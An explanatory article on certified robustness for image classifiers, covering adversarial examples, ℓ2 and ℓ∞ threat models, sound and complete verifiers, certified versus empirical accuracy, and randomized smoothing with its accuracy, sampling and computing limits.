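# Certified robustness and why its guarantees stayed too weak for deployment

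## What a robustness certificate promises

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning research that aims to prove, for a given input to a trained model, that no small change to that input can alter the model's output. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. It specifies a size of change and covers every change up to that size, including those nobody has tried. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. These programs, today usually neural networks, take in a picture as a list of pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. Certification has obvious appeal for security, but Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), who defend it in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, concede that practitioners have not widely adopted it.

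### Small changes and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made one for GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by changing every pixel value in a photograph by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same, but the model's label changed. In the field's standard illustration, which Mangal and colleagues reprint, a change like this makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

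The method takes one step, in which the attacker computes whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the model's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough. If a model's score is a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε × m × n. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so with m = 0.1 and ε = 2/255 the score moves by about 2.4, although no single pixel has changed visibly. A later and stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step many times and pulls the picture back within the allowed distance after each step.

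A claim of robustness means nothing without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do, because an attacker who may replace the whole picture can get any label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model in terms of the attacker's goal (any wrong label, or one in particular), knowledge and capabilities. Work on certificates usually assumes the worst case for knowledge, an attacker who knows the model completely, and limits the size of the change the attacker can make. There are two common ways to measure that size.

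A picture has two grey pixels, with values 0.8 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Darkening them to 0.5 and 0.3 changes the values by 0.3 and 0.4. The ℓ2 norm of this change is its Euclidean length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, here 0.4. The radius of a robustness claim is the size of the largest change it covers, written ε when the researcher fixes it in advance and R when a method computes it for one input.

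A radius is close to meaningless without its norm, because the same change to a full-sized picture can have very different sizes under ℓ∞ and ℓ2. If every one of those 3,072 values moves by 2/255, the ℓ∞ norm is 2/255, under 0.01, while the ℓ2 norm is 0.43. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

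Neither norm describes what real attackers do, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the norms are still useful because they set limits exact enough to test a claim against, and because a model that fails within those limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too.

### Robustness at a point, and a proof of it

Write F(x) for the label that a classifier gives to input x. The classifier is locally robust at x, with radius ε in a chosen norm, if

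F(x′) = F(x) for every valid input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The correct label appears nowhere in this definition. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is locally robust everywhere.

A classifier gives each class a raw score, or logit, and returns the class with the highest. A robustness certificate must prove that the right label keeps the highest score across infinitely many pictures. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, frames this proof as a minimisation problem. The quantity to minimise is the lead that the right label's score has over a rival class's score anywhere within the radius. If the smallest lead is above zero for every rival, no allowed change can flip the label. The proof doesn't need the exact minimum, because a positive number that provably lies below it is enough.

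The two-pixel picture gives a small example. A classifier computes 3a + 4b − 2.7 from pixels a and b, and answers "light" if the result is positive and "dark" if it is negative. The original picture, (0.8, 0.7), scores 2.4 + 2.8 − 2.7 = 2.5. The weights (3, 4) have length 5, so a change of ℓ2 length r lowers the score by at most 5r, and no change shorter than 0.5 can turn the answer to "dark". A change of ℓ∞ size r lowers the score by at most (3 + 4)r, so every change below about 0.357 is safe. Each of these bounds is a complete certificate. The ℓ2 bound cannot be any larger, because darkening the picture to (0.5, 0.3), a change of length exactly 0.5, brings the score to zero.

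Neural networks have no such formula, so a program called a verifier has to check whether the model is robust. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input at which the model is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it also settles every case with either a proof or an adversarial example. Suppose a verifier for the two-pixel classifier used the bound 10r instead of 5r. It would still be sound, because the score never falls by more than 10r, but it would certify only changes shorter than 0.25. It would fail to certify a radius of 0.4, even though the classifier is robust at that radius. When a verifier like this fails to certify an input, either an adversarial example exists or the bound is too loose. Most verifiers that can handle large networks are incomplete, since exact verification is NP-complete and its running time can grow very quickly with network size. A complete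 verifier that reaches its time limit also leaves the question unresolved.

Some certificates are also probabilistic. In the method of Cohen and colleagues, the verifier draws random samples, and an unlucky draw can produce a wrong certificate. In their experiments, the chance of this was at most 0.1% for each certificate.

### Clean, certified and empirical accuracy

Robustness at one picture is of little interest alone, so researchers count over a test set. Suppose a model has gone through 100 test images at a fixed radius, with these results:

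| Images | Label on the unmodified image | Attacks | Verifier | Correct and truly robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | correct | all failed | certified | yes |
| 15 | correct | all failed | not certified | unknown |
| 30 | correct | one succeeded | not certified | no |
| 3 | wrong | not relevant | certified | no |
| 7 | wrong | not relevant | not certified | no |

Clean accuracy, the share of unmodified images that the model labels correctly, is 90%. Empirical robust accuracy, the share that it still labels correctly under a fixed set of attacks, is 60%. Certified accuracy, the share that the model labels correctly and the verifier certifies, is 45%. The three certified but mislabelled images do not count towards certified accuracy, because the proof shows only that the wrong label is stable.

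True robust accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly under every allowed change. It is at least 45%, because the verifier is sound and all 45 certified and correct images therefore count towards it. It is at most 60%, because the 30 broken images have known counterexamples and only the 15 open cases could still add to the 45. Better attacks can only lower the upper bound, and better verifiers can only raise the lower one. If a complete verifier proved nine of the open cases robust and found adversarial examples for the other six, both bounds would be 54%.

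*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports the exact error under attack for a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network had 4,804 internal units, and the attack could perturb each image within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. PGD had shown that the error was at least 4.11%, and an earlier certificate had shown that it was at most 5.82%. The paper's complete verifier settled every test image, in an average of 3.5 seconds each, and found that the error was 4.38%. Of the 10,000 test images, 27 had adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

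Larger networks leave a gap, and its width depends heavily on how the network was trained. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained one architecture in several ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and evaluated every version at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Three of their results, in per cent:

| Training method | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
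| PGD adversarial training (trains on attacked pictures) | 88.67 | ≈ 0 | 72.41 |
| IBP (trains on provable bounds) | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| MTL-IBP (mixes the two) | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

For the IBP network, the true figure is known to within about a tenth of a point. For the adversarially trained one, it could be almost anything up to 72%. Its "≈ 0" means that the verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images and certified none of them, not that the network is fragile. Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers, when they can finish, often certify high robustness for networks with strong empirical defences, which suggests that the true figure is well above zero here too. But we can't tell from these numbers whether the adversarially trained network is more robust than the MTL-IBP one, which has a proven 64.41%. Getting that proof meant giving up about ten points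 of clean accuracy.

Certified accuracy is measured on a sample. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy over the whole data distribution is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who stays within the radius ε. Their proof assumes that inputs with different correct labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the correct label never changes within ε of a natural input. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, certified accuracy on 10,000 test images is within about 1.4 percentage points of its value over the whole distribution, with 95% confidence. With 100 images, the margin is about 14 points.

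Researchers turned to proofs because testing a model against known attacks gives only an upper bound on its robustness, which a stronger attack could lower. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers had quickly shown that most published defences relied on faulty evaluations, usually by building a stronger attack or one tailored to the defence. A certificate avoids this problem because it holds against every attack within its threat model, including ones not yet invented.

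### Three activities under one name

"Certified" can describe a way of training a model, a way of measuring it, or what a running system does with each input. Mangal and colleagues distinguish these meanings, and much confusion about what the field has delivered comes from treating them as the same.

Certified training changes the training procedure to make the network easier to verify afterwards. Some methods minimise a sound upper bound on the worst-case error, but Mao and colleagues note that the more effective recent ones train on approximations that are not sound. This is legitimate because a separate verifier supplies the proof after training, and a network that has not been through that step has no guarantee.

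Evaluators certify a test set once, before release, to compute the certified accuracy reported in the tables above. They have the correct labels and can wait minutes for each image. The result describes the model in general, so users cannot infer from it whether the model is robust at a particular new image.

To certify at the moment of use, the system runs the verifier on every incoming input, returns the label if the verifier certifies it, and otherwise abstains, giving no answer. Suppose an attacker changed an original picture by at most ε and sent the result. If the verifier certifies the label, it has proved that the label is constant everywhere within ε of the picture it received. Distance is the same in both directions, so the original lies inside that region, and the system returns the label it would have given to the original. That label may still be wrong, and Cullen, Montague and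 colleagues (2025), in *Position*, dispute how much can be concluded from such a certificate when the input may already have been attacked.

On the 100 images above, a system of this kind would answer 48 times, 45 of them correctly. It would abstain on the other 52, though the underlying model labels 45 of those correctly. The verifier must also be fast enough for practical use. Mangal and colleagues cite verifiers that needed up to five minutes per case to settle 80% of cases on a small, adversarially trained network, which is acceptable in a laboratory but too slow for a product when someone is waiting. An attacker can also exploit abstention. Inputs built to fail the check cannot force a certified wrong answer within the threat model, but they can stop the system from answering at all.

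## Randomized smoothing: a proof from noisy votes

In 2019, no verifier that traces what happens inside a network could handle a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. It runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input, takes a majority vote, and calculates a certified radius from how lopsided the vote is. The certificate covers only the vote, so the original classifier is still as easy to fool as before.

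### From a classifier to a vote

Take any classifier f and call it the base classifier. Its smoothed version g returns, for an input x, the class that f is most likely to return on x plus random noise:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise η adds an independent random number to each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The user sets one σ in advance for all inputs. Typical values are large. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically shifts a pixel by half the distance from black to white, far more than any change the certificate will cover. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this heavy noise "drowns out" the small adversarial change.

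Their theorem turns the vote into a radius. Suppose that f, on noisy copies of x, returns class A with probability at least pA and returns each other class with probability at most pB, where pA is at least as large as pB. Then g returns A at every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a share of the vote into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With only two classes, pB can be set to 1 − pA. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

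The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a neural network of any size and architecture, or not a neural network at all. This made the method attractive, because nobody knows which convenient mathematical properties a large modern network has.

### Why the worst base classifier is a straight cut

The two-class case contains the main idea of the proof. An attacker adds a fixed change δ to an input x that the smoothed classifier labels A. The label stays the same if the base classifier f still returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. The proof assumes only that f returns A on at least a share pA of the noisy copies of x. Of all the classifiers that meet this condition, Cohen and colleagues find the one that does worst at x + δ, and show that even this one returns A on more than half of the noisy copies when δ is short enough.

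Noisy copies of x and noisy copies of x + δ form two clouds of points with the same shape, and the clouds overlap heavily if δ is short. A two-class classifier divides the space into an A region and a B region. In the worst case, the A region contains exactly a fraction pA of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second.

Suppose one small patch of space holds 1% of the first cloud and 3% of the second, and another patch holds 1% of the first and 0.5% of the second. Labelling either patch A adds 1 percentage point to A's vote at x, but at x + δ the first patch adds 3 points and the second only 0.5. So the worst classifier gives the label A to the patches where the second cloud is thinnest relative to the first, until those patches hold a share pA of the first cloud. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933, which statisticians use to find the best test for deciding which of two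 distributions a sample came from.

For two Gaussian distributions of equal width, the ratio of the densities at a point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ. The points where the shifted density is lowest relative to the original therefore lie on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so the worst base classifier is linear.

The rest is a matter of measuring distances. Along the direction of δ, the first cloud is a bell curve centred on x with standard deviation σ, so a boundary that leaves a share pA on the A side must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The attacker's change moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, the length of δ. The share left on the A side is then

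Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Under the worst classifier, A keeps more than half the vote exactly when the centre of the noise has not reached the boundary, which means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). The certified radius is the distance from x to that boundary. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.8, the radius is 0.42. A change of length 0.3 leaves A with at least about 60% of the vote, whereas a change of length 0.5 could cut its share to 44%.

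With more than two classes, the same argument also bounds the rival's share of the vote. In the worst case, the rival's region lies on the far side of a second flat boundary, and its share grows from pB to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Requiring A's smallest possible share to exceed the rival's largest and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the full formula.

The argument also shows that the formula can't be improved without more information about f. For any change δ longer than R, the linear classifier in the proof has the same known vote shares at x, but its smoothed version gives a different answer at x + δ. The changes that the vote shares can certify therefore form exactly an ℓ2 ball, which is why Gaussian smoothing gives ℓ2 guarantees even though the definition of g contains no norm.

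We can check the formula on the two-pixel classifier from the previous section, where we already know the radius. Its weight vector has length 5, and the "light" picture had a score of 2.5 and lay 0.5 from the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.5 changes the score by a normal variable with standard deviation 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the classifier labels a noisy copy "light" with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%. The theorem gives R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 0.5, which is the true distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that the formula gives the true distance for every two-class linear classifier, and that smoothing such a classifier doesn't change its answers.

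For other base classifiers, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct an example on a number line. In one version, σ is 1, and f returns B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, the noise lands in the B interval 46% of the time, so A wins with 54%. At any other x, the noise lands there even less often. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A everywhere, and no perturbation of any size can change that, but the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.1 at x = 0. This is because the certificate uses only the vote shares, and a linear classifier whose boundary lies 0.1 away would produce the same 54% to 46% vote.

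Shortly afterwards, two other groups published a more general result, which Cohen and colleagues note in their paper. If p(x) is the share of the vote that a class receives at x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, which means its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ. Smoothing imposes this limit however erratic the base classifier is, and the formula for R follows from it.

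### Estimating the vote

For a neural network, no one can compute pA exactly, so the certificate has to come from a sample. Cohen and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Add random noise to x 100 times, run f on each copy, and take the most frequent answer as the candidate class A.
2. Add fresh noise to x 100,000 times, run f again, and count the votes for A.
3. Compute from the count a lower confidence bound on pA. The method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard one for yes-or-no counts, and the bound exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most α = 0.001.
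4. If the bound is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The candidate comes from a separate batch because a class chosen for its high count in one batch tends to be overrepresented in that batch.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 votes go to A. The observed share is 0.99, the lower bound is about 0.989, and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29. Multiplying by σ gives a certified radius of about 1.14. If only 80,000 votes go to A, the lower bound is about 0.796, Φ⁻¹(0.796) is 0.83, and the radius falls to about 0.41. With 50,300 votes, A has a majority in the sample, but the lower bound is 0.498, so the procedure abstains. Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius, because a finite sample cannot prove that pA is 1.

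Step 4 replaces pB with 1 minus the bound, as if every vote that did not go to A went to a single other class. This gives a smaller radius than necessary when those votes are scattered. In the 80,000-vote case, if the verifier could show that no other class had more than 5%, the full formula would give a radius of about 0.62 instead of 0.41. Cohen and colleagues accepted the smaller radius because in their experiments the remaining votes usually did go mostly to one class.

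Predicting a label without certifying a radius can take far fewer samples. The prediction procedure draws n noisy copies of the input, finds the two classes with the most votes, and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly produce the gap between them. If the probability of a gap that large is α or less, the procedure returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. It returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues labelled 65% of pictures correctly using 100 copies and 0.15 seconds per picture, with 12% abstentions. With 10,000 copies, abstentions fell to 1% and accuracy rose to 69%. These abstention rates are for ordinary pictures, and an attacker can raise them by pushing inputs towards an even split of the votes.

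The share of test pictures that the procedure certifies only approximates true certified accuracy, because a few certificates may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues derive a small correction for this. If the procedure certifies 49% of 500 test pictures at some radius, their formula implies, with 99% confidence, that the smoothed classifier is correct and robust at that radius on at least 48.2% of them.

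### From differential privacy to ImageNet

Earlier researchers had tried averaging a classifier's answers over noise as a defence, but had not proved any guarantees for it. According to Cohen and colleagues, Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first proof, using differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for databases. An analyst adds enough noise to a published result that altering one person's record barely changes the probability of any outcome. Lecuyer and colleagues treated a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. If a small change to the picture can move each class's probability only slightly, a class with a large enough lead will stay ahead. They called the method PixelDP, proved guarantees for the ℓ2 norm and for the sum of absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), and trained the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet.

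Bai Li and colleagues then used tools from information theory to prove a larger ℓ2 radius for the same Gaussian noise. Their guarantee and the earlier one from Lecuyer and colleagues were both loose, meaning the smoothed classifier was always more robust than they indicated. Cohen and colleagues replaced the borrowed inequalities with an exact worst-case calculation. For the same vote, their radius is moderately larger than Li's and much larger than Lecuyer's, so the same network has a higher certified accuracy without retraining.

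Their ImageNet results, in per cent, come from 500 test pictures:

| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 44 |

Each row is a different model. σ has to be fixed beforehand, so no model combines the first row's accuracy with the third row's radius. The σ = 1.00 model reaches radius 3.0, but it certifies only 38% at radius 0.5, and its clean accuracy is 23 points lower than that of the σ = 0.25 model. More noise lets the same vote certify a larger radius but destroys detail that the base classifier needs.

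These numbers are low, but random guessing on ImageNet would get only 0.1%, and smoothing was then the only certified defence that worked on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, which other certified defences could handle, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the largest network that Wong and colleagues had released in 2018, which came with a deterministic certificate. A smoothed 110-layer network did better at every radius. A smoothed network with the same small architecture as Wong and colleagues' still did better at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the other method's training, which often drives many of the network's weights to zero, while smoothing leaves the base network free to use its full capacity. The comparison slightly favours smoothing, because its certificates have a small chance of error and the deterministic ones do not.

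### Getting more votes from the base classifier

The theorem holds for any f, but it guarantees very little when f is an ordinary network. Heavily noised pictures look unlike anything in the training set, so the network's votes scatter across labels. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured this at σ = 0.5 in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. Smoothed networks that had been trained only on clean pictures correctly labelled 8.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.4% of ImageNet pictures. To avoid this problem, Cohen and colleagues, like Lecuyer's group before them, trained the base classifier on noisy pictures with the correct labels, which raised the two figures to 63.4% and 56.5% in Lin's comparison.

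The formula for R is already the best possible given the vote, so the main later gains in certified accuracy have come from base classifiers that vote more consistently under noise. In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues used adversarial training to achieve this. They searched for small changes to each training picture that would mislead the smoothed classifier, then trained the base classifier on the changed pictures. The changes have to mislead the smoothed classifier because the certificate describes the vote, not any single answer of f. A table in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) lists this method at 56% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 43% at radius 1.0, compared with 49% and 37% for training on plain noise. Other researchers added terms to the training objective that reward large radii or stable votes,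 or averaged several networks. In the same table, these variants reach 50% to 57% at radius 0.5 and 43% to 45% at radius 1.0.

The other route is to clean the picture before passing it to the network. A denoiser D takes a noisy picture and estimates the original. Since f(D(x + η)) is still a function of a noisy picture, the theorem applies unchanged, and f can be an ordinary network that was never trained on noisy pictures. Salman and colleagues tried this in 2020 with denoisers they had trained for the purpose, but certified only 33% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, fewer than Cohen and colleagues had.

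The idea became competitive in 2022, when Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models are image generators trained to reverse a process that adds Gaussian noise to a picture in many small steps, which is almost exactly the job that smoothing requires. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. It first finds the diffusion step whose noise level corresponds to σ and rescales the noisy picture to match. The model then estimates all the noise at once, and subtracting the estimate gives a cleaned picture for the classifier. Removing the noise over many steps, as diffusion models normally do, would be slow and would let errors build up.

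The method of Carlini and Tramèr's group needs no new training, and its classifier can be swapped for a better one. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for instance, puts a ready-made classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet behind its denoiser. The method's certified accuracy depends on the components. Lei and colleagues re-ran it with a classifier of 81% clean accuracy and got a certified accuracy of 61.0% at radius 0.5 and 41.4% at radius 1.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues list 62% and 54% for it at the same radii, and 13% at radius 3.0.

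Two groups improved on these numbers in 2025. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune the classifier to handle the denoiser's mistakes. When the denoiser misjudges the noise, the cleaned picture equals the original plus about σ times the error, so at high σ the classifier receives pictures unlike any it was trained on. They search for the noise that misleads the classifier most after denoising, and train the classifier on those cases. Lei and colleagues merge the denoiser and the classifier into one network. They first train it to represent a picture the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it to predict labels from noisy pictures. Certification is faster than with a separate diffusion model because each vote takes only one pass through one network.

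Certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, has moved as follows:

| | Test pictures | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 49 | 37 | 12 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 500 | 64.0 | 51.2 | not reported |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 74 | 64 | 29 |

Clean accuracy rose as well. The models in the last row score 79% on unmodified pictures at the two smaller radii and 68% at radius 3.0, where Cohen's model had 44%. But the last row was tested on 100 pictures, which by the bound in the previous section leaves a margin of about 14 points either way, so its lead over Lei and colleagues is uncertain. The result at radius 3.0 is still striking, because Hedayatnia and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies per picture, and certifying that radius at σ = 1.0 requires that no more than three of the 10,000 votes go against the winner.

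The ImageNet figures also combine the effects of better methods and bigger models. Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard network of its time. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a newer classifier with 87 million parameters (adjustable weights) behind a diffusion model with 552 million. Their CIFAR-10 experiments are a fairer test because every method uses the same 110-layer classifier, although the denoising methods still add a diffusion model. At radius 1.0, training on noise certifies 22.0%, adversarial training 39.6%, and their method 46.6%. At radius 0.5, the figures are 43.0%, 63.4% and 62.8%, so adversarial training, a technique from 2019, is still level with the newest method. Denoising seems to help mainly at larger radii.

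In 2026, Lin and colleagues reported 58.2% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 46.5% at radius 1.0, using a network trained without noise and about a tenth of the usual computing time. They saved time by running the network once on the clean picture instead of on noisy copies. They approximated its behaviour nearby by straight-line extrapolation and calculated how noise would spread the class scores if that approximation were exact. They then drew 100,000 votes from the resulting distribution and put the count into Cohen's formula.

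Lin and colleagues present their results as formal guarantees, but there are good reasons to doubt that they are certificates in the sense of Cohen's theorem. The confidence bound accounts for sampling error in the draws from the approximation, but not for the gap between the approximation and the network. Their own CIFAR-10 results suggest that this gap is very large. For networks trained without noise, their method gives 85.4% accuracy at radius 0, while sampling such a network directly gives 8.4%. At radius 0.5, the figures are 81.1% and 0.8%. They prove that one step of the approximation becomes accurate as the spread of the scores shrinks, but the bound contains an unspecified constant, and the procedure never subtracts the error from pA. Treating the approximation as the classifier being certified doesn't solve the problem, because Cohen's proof compares the votes of one fixed f at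 x and at x + δ, and the extrapolation at x + δ is a different function from the one at x.

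## Why smoothing certifies only small radii at high cost

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA), so adding more noise (σ) or training the classifier to give the top class a larger share of the vote (pA) enlarges it. But more noise destroys content that the classifier needs, and a finite sample limits how large a share can be proved. The radius also bounds the total size of the attacker's change, measured by its ℓ2 norm. If the attacker may change every pixel, the guarantee covers only a small change to each one, and that change shrinks as the image gets larger.

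### What noise does to a class

In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at seven noise levels, smoothed each with the σ used in training, and measured accuracy class by class. Six of the seven:

| σ | Worst class, % correct | Best class, % correct | Mean radius, all pictures | Mean radius, correct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
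| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5.4 | 53.2 | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The mean radius over all pictures, which counts a mislabelled picture as zero, peaks near σ = 0.5 and then falls, even though the mean over correctly classified pictures keeps rising. At σ = 3.00, the two means imply that only about 18% of pictures are still classified correctly. The effect varies by class, and results are worst for cats at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00.

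The uneven losses have a geometric cause. With d input values, a noise vector typically has length σ√d. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, a typical noisy copy therefore lies about 14 away from the original picture in ℓ2 distance, while the mean radii in the table are all below 2. So the vote depends on how the base classifier labels points far from the picture. If a class occupies a compact region, most noisy copies of its pictures fall outside that region, and the base classifier assigns them other labels. The smoothed classifier then returns that class over a smaller region than the base classifier does.

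Mohapatra and colleagues calculate how smoothing shrinks a class whose region is a ball of radius R. The class gets its most votes at the centre of the ball, so with two classes the smoothed region vanishes once more than half the noise around the centre falls outside the ball. For R = 1, this happens at σ = 0.651 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in 50. For c classes in d dimensions, they prove that the region has vanished once σ exceeds R√(c/d). Regions that are open on one side, like a cone, don't vanish, but narrow ones shrink in proportion to σ. With two classes, every such region shrinks unless it is half the space, in which case the boundary is linear and smoothing doesn't change it.

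All valid pictures fit inside a ball of radius √d/2 around uniform mid-grey. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that if a class's region lies within that ball, no picture in it can get a certificate at σ = 0.708 or above, however large the picture. But some regions of Cohen and colleagues' σ = 1.00 model must extend well beyond valid pixel values, because the model certified 38% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5. Training on noisy pictures can extend the regions, because it gives the network out-of-range inputs with the right labels. Smoothing does far more damage without such training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on clean pictures scored between 78% and 96% on every class before smoothing. At σ = 0.5, its smoothed version scored 0% on at least eight of the ten classes and 98% on one, which suggests it gave nearly every picture the same label.

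Noise training also has limits. Mohapatra and colleagues varied the number of noisy copies of each training picture. At σ = 0.50, using ten copies instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 46% to 51%, but using fifty lowered it to 0%. They recommend avoiding large values of σ.

### A ceiling on what a vote can prove

Suppose the base classifier returns A for every possible input. The smoothed classifier is then robust at every radius, but a verifier that only counts votes cannot establish this. If pA were below α^(1/n), the chance of n unanimous votes would be below α. A unanimous vote therefore shows that pA is at least α^(1/n), and Cohen and colleagues know of no tighter bound. The largest radius that n votes can certify is

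σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

At their usual α of 0.001, this gives:

| Noisy copies n | Lower bound on pA | Largest radius | At σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the largest certifiable radius than the one before, because the tail of the bell curve thins quickly. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes. With 100,000 copies, a σ = 0.25 model cannot certify a radius of 1.0 for any picture. In the graphs of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero at this ceiling. The practical way to raise the ceiling is to increase σ, which brings back the damage described above.

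The votes are also slow to collect. On one graphics card of the time, 100,000 runs of the network took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. The 500 pictures that Cohen's group certified would have taken about 15 GPU-hours. Predicting an ImageNet picture's label from 100 noisy copies, without certifying a radius, takes 0.15 seconds, roughly a seven-hundredth of the time needed to certify it.

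Faster hardware has not solved this, partly because researchers now certify larger networks. Lin and colleagues used a much newer graphics card and a newer type of network, and needed 123.5 seconds to certify each ImageNet picture. They needed more than 11 minutes to certify one small CIFAR-10 picture on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, even with a network designed to be compact.

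### The same radius in another norm

If an attacker may change each of d values by up to ε, the whole change can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. The two standard datasets compare as follows:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (224 × 224 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Input values d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| ℓ∞ radius guaranteed by an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
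| ℓ2 radius needed for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| ℓ2 radius needed for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 | 1.7 | 12.2 |

On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is thus too small to cover a change of one brightness step (1/255) to every value. It covers a one-step change to any 16,000 or so of the 150,528 values, or a 127-step change to a single value. Guaranteeing robustness to changes of up to 8/255 in every value would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. The certified radius is at most 3.81σ, even if all 100,000 votes agree, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the distance from black to white.

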